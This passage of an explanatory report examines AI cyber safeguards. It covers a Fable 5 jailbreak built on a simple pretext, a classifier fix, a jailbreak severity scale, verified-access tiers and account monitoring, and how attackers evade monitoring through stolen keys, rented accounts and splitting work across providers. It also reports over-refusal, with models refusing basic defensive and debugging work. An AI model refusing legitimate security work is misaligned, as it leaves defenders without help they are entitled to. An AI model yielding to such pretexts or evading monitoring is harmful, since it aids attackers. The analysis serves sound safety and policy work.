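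The signatories, including Moussouris and the computer scientist Paul Vixie, accepted that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they are "uniquely good". They argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they didn't regard as an offensive capability, and that other models could do the same. They wanted the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

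They also pointed out that Fable 5 was already unusually strict. According to CyberScoop, security workers joked on launch day about the basic defensive tasks it refused. The Commerce Department had taken no action against OpenAI's Daybreak, although Daybreak offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

The number of signatures is evidence of what security professionals think about the principle. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's technique, because Moussouris writes that her colleagues hadn't read the paper when they signed. The letter's main argument also weakens its complaint about harm to defenders. If other models are nearly as good, a defender who lost Fable 5 for three weeks could have switched to one.

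Writing for Luta Security, Moussouris argues that defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm that it works. She says a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign and open-weight models outside US export controls would soon match Fable 5.

Moussouris had dealt with overly broad export rules before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to their control list. The wording also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris was one of the US experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

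Willison (2026), the programmer who had distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking, agreed with her. He wrote that coding models exist partly to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. He thought officials without technical training had heard for months that models that could create cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous, and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

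### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as "99.9%", which is more precise than the one Anthropic gave.)

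The figure covers one technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier catches a reworded version. In Shen and colleagues' tests, rewording had made many of the old ChatGPT jailbreaks work again.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The block rate suggests that she was wrong about the fix, at least for this wording. She seems to have been right about the effect on defenders, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more often.

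It is also unclear how much the fix improved security. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. For the code in Amazon's report, the new classifier therefore moves the work to another model that can do it. The classifier would meaningfully improve security only for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes testing the technique on such flaws.

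As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could test both before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the episode an example of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

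Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by the affair, released its GPT-5.6 models in stages instead of giving them to the public at once.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

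An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and models | No gain | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
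| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic lets the assessor raise this level but not lower it. The assessor may raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, if it becomes worse in combination with others, or if it has revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

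If an assessor gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the assessor doesn't score it on the other axes.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless database attack that appears in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

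### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a widely used component that records programs' activity, and it let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something very valuable that he couldn't get elsewhere. The assessor would rate capability gain as high and go on to the other three axes.

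If the technique could find only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, and its total would look modest for a flaw that exposed servers across the world. The assessor could then raise the level under the rule about critical flaws in widely used software. If the technique also found other kinds of flaw, it would score higher for breadth and might not need the adjustment.

Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would give an attacker nothing new. Its capability gain would be zero and it would rate CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

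That is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains from one answer, but it can mislead as a measure of the jailbreak. A model that could work out Log4Shell without having read about it might also find flaws that nobody knows about yet. A tester who tries the jailbreak only on a famous old flaw will record no capability gain and won't learn whether the model can find new ones.

Amazon's report has the same problem, because the technique's rating would depend on the examples that Amazon's researchers happened to use. If Anthropic is right that weaker models matched everything in the report, the technique gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. It would still score higher on other axes, since newspapers have printed the central prompt and anyone can type it.

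A plain pretext could score differently depending on the model. "This is for a bug bounty" would get nearly full marks for discoverability, because anyone can think of it, and for ease of use if it worked on the first or second try. It should rate as a severe jailbreak if it unlocked expert-level exploits on the most capable model available, but it would rate CJS-0 if it unlocked only what free models already provide, even if the user then robbed someone.

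### Who measures the baseline

A capability gain is the difference between two measurements, and the scale leaves room for argument about both. An assessor has to decide which existing tools count, how hard to try with them, and whether to include jailbroken answers from other companies' models. FAR.AI found that an attacker could buy universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 cheaply. If the baseline includes Grok 4.5's jailbroken answers, its weak safeguards make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious.

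This may be accurate, because an attacker who can get help from Grok 4.5 doesn't need Fable 5 for the same job. But if every developer measures its model against the help attackers can already get from other models, the baseline can rise with each release without any jailbreak ever scoring highly.

The developer also has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower a provisional score only partly limits its freedom to play down a finding, because an assessor who starts by giving zero for capability gain never calculates a total. A company that wanted to minimize a jailbreak would only have to argue for a zero on this first score.

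Barton-Cooper and Gleave write from experience that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. With a shared scale, the company and the tester would at least have to argue about the same four scores, but the scale wouldn't settle the argument if the company kept the final say.

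Only developers can search their records for earlier uses of a jailbreak or run it on the unguarded version of the model to see how much ability it unlocks. It would be reasonable for the developer to supply this access and for an outside body, such as CAISI or the UK institute, to choose the comparison models and publish the score. The assessor should try the jailbreak on difficult flaws that aren't public as well as on any examples that came with the report. Such tests would take time, so a government facing a new jailbreak on a Friday afternoon would still have to act on a rough guess.

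Writing the scale gives Anthropic an advantage. It published the draft days after the controls ended, and the scale would probably have given a zero rating to the finding that led to the withdrawal of its best product. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but described the company as trying to write rules that the whole industry might have to follow. Anthropic's advantage doesn't make the scale wrong, but officials who had treated the same finding as a national security threat would want to examine the capability axis closely before accepting it.

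### Whether others adopted the scale

Anthropic uses the scale in its programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the company assesses reports by how well known the technique is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool and how much it unlocks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate ordinary security flaws.

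No other developer appears to have adopted the CJS scale under that name by December 2026. But in November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic according to Kumari's *Explained*, released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

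The forum's version also has four scores (capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery), but they run from 0 to 3. Capability gain again limits the final rating. A jailbreak gets the top score if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It gets a zero if it adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do, though the forum stresses that developers should still deal with such cases through their usual policies.

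For example, jailbreaking a model into carrying out a denial-of-service attack gives a user little, because he could buy the attack on the black market or use a model with fewer safeguards. By that reasoning, the man in the Talos collection who got a model to write denial-of-service tools might have used a jailbreak rated zero. But he kept returning to the model for repairs, so it evidently gave him something he hadn't found elsewhere. An assessor who compares only finished attacks would miss the value of this repeated help.

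The forum invited comments until December 21 and advised companies not to rely on the framework before then.

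## Checking who the user is, and watching accounts over time

A conversation can't prove that a user owns a server, but a developer can ask for evidence about the user before granting access, as a bank does before opening an account. It can also judge users by what their accounts do over weeks or months. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from the two companies' own announcements and help pages.

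### Who gets into OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting security workers in February 2026 through a pilot scheme described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme is now part of Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red is for attack testing and exploit research.

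Any adult can apply for Blue. Only organizations can apply for Red, although OpenAI mentions a few individual exceptions. Applicants go through a government ID check, give basic facts about their business and describe the work they want to do. Since September 1, 2026, individuals have also had to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device they must have at hand, so a stolen password alone won't open the account.

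Organizations also accept OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which makes a false statement on the application a breach of contract. They may not share or sell their access, and they must report any unauthorized use immediately. If someone misuses an organization's credentials, the organization must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, without the usual cap. These terms give a real company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they do little to deter a criminal who applied under a false name.

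Different levels of approval unlock very different amounts of help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under Red, completed 95.0%. An impostor who passes the Blue checks therefore gains very little help with this kind of attack, though he gets more help finding flaws.

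OpenAI restricts its Astra models more tightly. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, Astra would review code for security but would not create exploits. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners got its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI said Blue users would get them later. By the end of November, however, Blue users could get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organization also had Red approval, and for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they needed Red itself. Independent bug hunters normally can't apply for Red, so they get Astra with the same safeguards as ordinary users.

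Users need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model, which accepts requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should prevent accidents, but a dishonest researcher can set a false scope.

OpenAI monitors approved accounts, and approval doesn't exempt them from data retention. The Daybreak help page doesn't explain what data OpenAI records about these accounts or how long it keeps that data. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch, adds that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

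### What Anthropic asks for

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organizations it had chosen itself, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports about a dozen founding partners, then some 40 more, and 150 organizations in more than 15 countries by June. Anthropic is now expanding the project with the US government and concentrating on organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

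Everyone else has to apply. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, the program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026, and all three include recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Identity and intended use | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
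| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Identity, security capabilities and intended use | Attack testing, with models trained for it |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also a record of security work, and assurances about staff and equipment | Penetration tests, exploit development |
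| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Review in depth with the US government; authority to test such systems | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |

Red Team Access requires evidence that a chatbot user can't produce by typing. A testing firm can show that it holds a recognized accreditation or has been publicly credited with discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers sources it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

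These checks establish who the testers are, though they reveal much less about the particular test being run. A company's own attack team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation covers future tests that Anthropic knows nothing about.

Anthropic limits what approved users may do. Approval covers a user's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a second approval for that service. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

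Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organization already has an exemption. By default, the programme requires that people can review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic has largely kept the programme off Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews.

### Giving people the result instead of the model

Some defenders may not need to talk to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background. In one, Claude Security, a business customer selects code and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't then ask Mythos for an exploit, so a cover story wouldn't help them get one.

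This limits the damage a liar can do, even if Anthropic doesn't detect the lie. But a repair also shows where the flaw was, as Amazon's researchers demonstrated with Fable 5, and someone with stolen code could learn a lot from a good list of its weaknesses. Anthropic describes the product as scanning "code you own", but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership.

### The figures that are missing

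When GPT-5.4-Cyber was new, SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In November OpenAI still spoke of "thousands" of participants. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand is causing longer waits for Red Team Access. In *AppSec Santa (2026)*, a security newsletter, one researcher describes being blocked in the morning and verified about three hours later under the earlier version of the programme. He thought that his public, demonstrable work had helped.

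Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share it turns down or the number of approved users it has caught misusing their access. Those figures would matter more than the number of members. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a credential is useful evidence only if malicious applicants rarely get one, and nobody outside the companies can estimate how often they do. A low refusal rate could mean that few criminals apply or that reviewers believe the ones who do.

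The companies could measure this themselves by having testers apply under the names of invented firms, using forged documents. Banks and airports test their staff in much the same way.

### How a developer watches an account

Account monitoring relies on the fact that someone who lies to a model still has to keep working with it afterward. According to its safety overview, OpenAI gives its monitors more context on accounts it rates as higher risk and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from those users. Two people can therefore send Astra the same prompt and get different answers because of what they did earlier.

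Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and through investigations by its threat intelligence staff. Guru and colleagues describe how it then scores them, using an account's activity in the Claude app, in Claude Code and through direct connections to the model. The score combines three things:

risk score = threat posed by the person + contribution of the model + actual or potential impact

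Security analysts more often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total risk zero. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who openly wants to attack people and has obtained working malware, until investigators found a victim. Adding the factors flags that person earlier, but it also flags people with no bad intentions, such as a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a self-spreading attack. Guru and colleagues accept this because they want to know about dangerous output regardless of who receives it.

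Among the 832 banned accounts in the study, the clearest sign of a high-risk user was moving between machines on a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that difference arises because the scoring weights this activity heavily. A larger problem with using it as an alarm is that all 832 accounts were malicious, so the comparison only shows how to tell worse attackers from lesser ones, and honest penetration testers move between machines too.

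Verification could help here, because once most honest testers use approved accounts, movement between machines looks more suspicious when it comes from an unverified one. The monitor would still raise the alarm only after a break-in, since an attacker has to get into one of the victim's machines before moving to another.

### What gets an account banned, and how soon

Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off users who break their rules, but neither publishes a score or number of violations that leads to a ban. Anthropic doesn't seem to use its risk score as a threshold, since most of the banned accounts in the first half of the study had low scores. Within the verification programme, Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees a violation, and it may remove users who serve outside customers without approval. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer without a refund.

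An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it, which is a reason to keep it vague. But this vagueness also means an honest tester can't work out in advance what will count against her.

It is even harder to establish how quickly companies detect misuse. Guru and colleagues don't report how long any of the 832 accounts had been active before Anthropic banned them. Anthropic gave no start date for GTG-1002's campaign, and the user in Google's case who claimed to be playing capture-the-flag kept up his story for several weeks. These few cases can't establish a typical detection time, particularly because the fastest bans are the least likely to be publicized.

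The developers could publish the median time between an account's first clearly harmful request and its ban, and what the user obtained in that time. But these figures would leave out attackers who were never caught, so they would make the monitoring look faster than it is.

### Stolen accounts and rented names

Bans and identity checks both assume that the person using an account is the person who opened it. Trim's readers could buy someone else's Claude key for $4, and Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study seemed to be using stolen business accounts and access tokens. Besides free computing, a stolen business account gives the thief an ordinary history. Its owner may make thousands of requests a day, so a few more won't stand out, and a ban would disrupt a paying customer.

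A stolen account with verified access would be worth far more than one without it, which explains much of the security that Anthropic and OpenAI now require. Anthropic's Defense Access requires members to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it no longer accepts long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires long-lived keys to be switched off. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

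These measures should make resale much harder, since a key that expires within a week is worth little to a buyer. They help less if the attacker already controls a verified tester's computer, because he can wait until she signs in and then use her session. They also do nothing to stop a member from abusing his own access.

Restricted models have leaked in less sophisticated ways. According to Qiaeru, members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. The blog is a weak source for this, but the security gap it describes is familiar. Anthropic chose the model's 150 partner organizations, but not each of the many employees and contractors who work for them.

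An attacker who fails an identity check at one company can try a competitor with weaker safeguards or download an open-weight model, as the man behind the Telegram agent did when he switched to an uncensored one. Attackers can also split their work between companies. The attacker in Mexico used both Claude and ChatGPT, so each company could monitor only part of the operation. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it predicted that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. Verified access therefore gives defenders extra time, and how much depends on how far the restricted models stay ahead of the widely available ones.

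### What honest users pay

AI companies' records of security work are sensitive because a penetration tester's conversations can contain her client's passwords, network plans and unrepaired flaws. A reviewer at the AI company may read these conversations if an automated system flags them, and a thief who stole such records could use them to break into many companies. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let some organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which should ease this concern for large customers.

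Individuals must submit a passport or driving licence, and perhaps a selfie, but get less access than organizations do. Anthropic lets a lone bug hunter confirm flaws with reduced safeguards in place, but allows only organizations to develop exploits. A self-employed tester can't meet the rule for small firms, which requires two certified people, unless her firm has been publicly credited with discovering a flaw. These people are held back by a lack of the paperwork that organizations accumulate, not by a lack of skill.

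Foreign researchers face a milder version of the same problem. Both programmes' published rules admit individuals and don't require US citizenship, and Anthropic accepts national identity cards. But the most powerful access has favoured Americans. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were US ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

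OpenAI has since given its cyber models to official bodies abroad, including NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's CERT Polska used them to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, which the company then fixed. This is a good argument for giving foreign defenders access, but it doesn't show that an independent researcher in Warsaw could have done the same.

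### Who loses more from the safeguards

Moussouris thinks the whole approach slows defenders rather than skilled attackers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she notes that Anthropic admits its new classifier flags routine coding and debugging, which she says is what defence consists of. When Fable 5 passes such a request to a weaker model, the defender loses time or gets a worse answer. A skilled attacker, in her view, uses foreign models, open-weight models or another company's product that finds the same bugs. She compares the safeguards to the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which left browsers with weak ciphers that criminals exploited.

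She would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders. Others share her complaint about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In November, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

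She also wrote in the summer that most organizations needing help would never qualify for Mythos, a claim that is less accurate now. Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes recent Mythos models, and applicants are promised a decision within about two days. Because the wait is short, a defender with ordinary needs now loses less than she feared, though researchers still need an organization behind them for exploit work.

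One can argue against her that most attackers are unskilled, and that a safeguard is worth having even if it stops only them. The model's objections did slow the man who built denial-of-service tools. Axios reports that Cisco Talos found novices struggled to get further than building the tools for an attack, while experienced hackers gained a good deal from AI.

That finding gives the reply only limited support. The novices may have failed because attacks are difficult even without safeguards. And one French-speaking hacker, whom Talos judged to be a beginner or intermediate programmer, used an AI tool to scan 9,180 internet-facing computers for a well-known flaw and took credentials and source code from 54 systems. Any safeguards the tool had didn't stop him. Also, if a few skilled groups cause most of the harm, stopping many beginners won't reduce it much.

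Both sides have commercial interests. Moussouris runs a company that helps businesses manage vulnerabilities. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards security customers as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to charge for access that the public version doesn't provide.

An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give beginners and experienced hackers the same attack to attempt on a practice network, and randomly assign each person a closed model with its safeguards on, the same model without them, or the best open-weight model. If experienced hackers finish about as fast with the open-weight model as with the unguarded closed one, the safeguards barely slow them and Moussouris is right about that group. If beginners succeed only with the unguarded closed model, the safeguards help stop them.

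The defenders' losses also need measuring, by the flaws they repair and the hours they spend rather than by how annoyed they are. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access. It could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and compare how many serious flaws those admitted and those still waiting find and fix.
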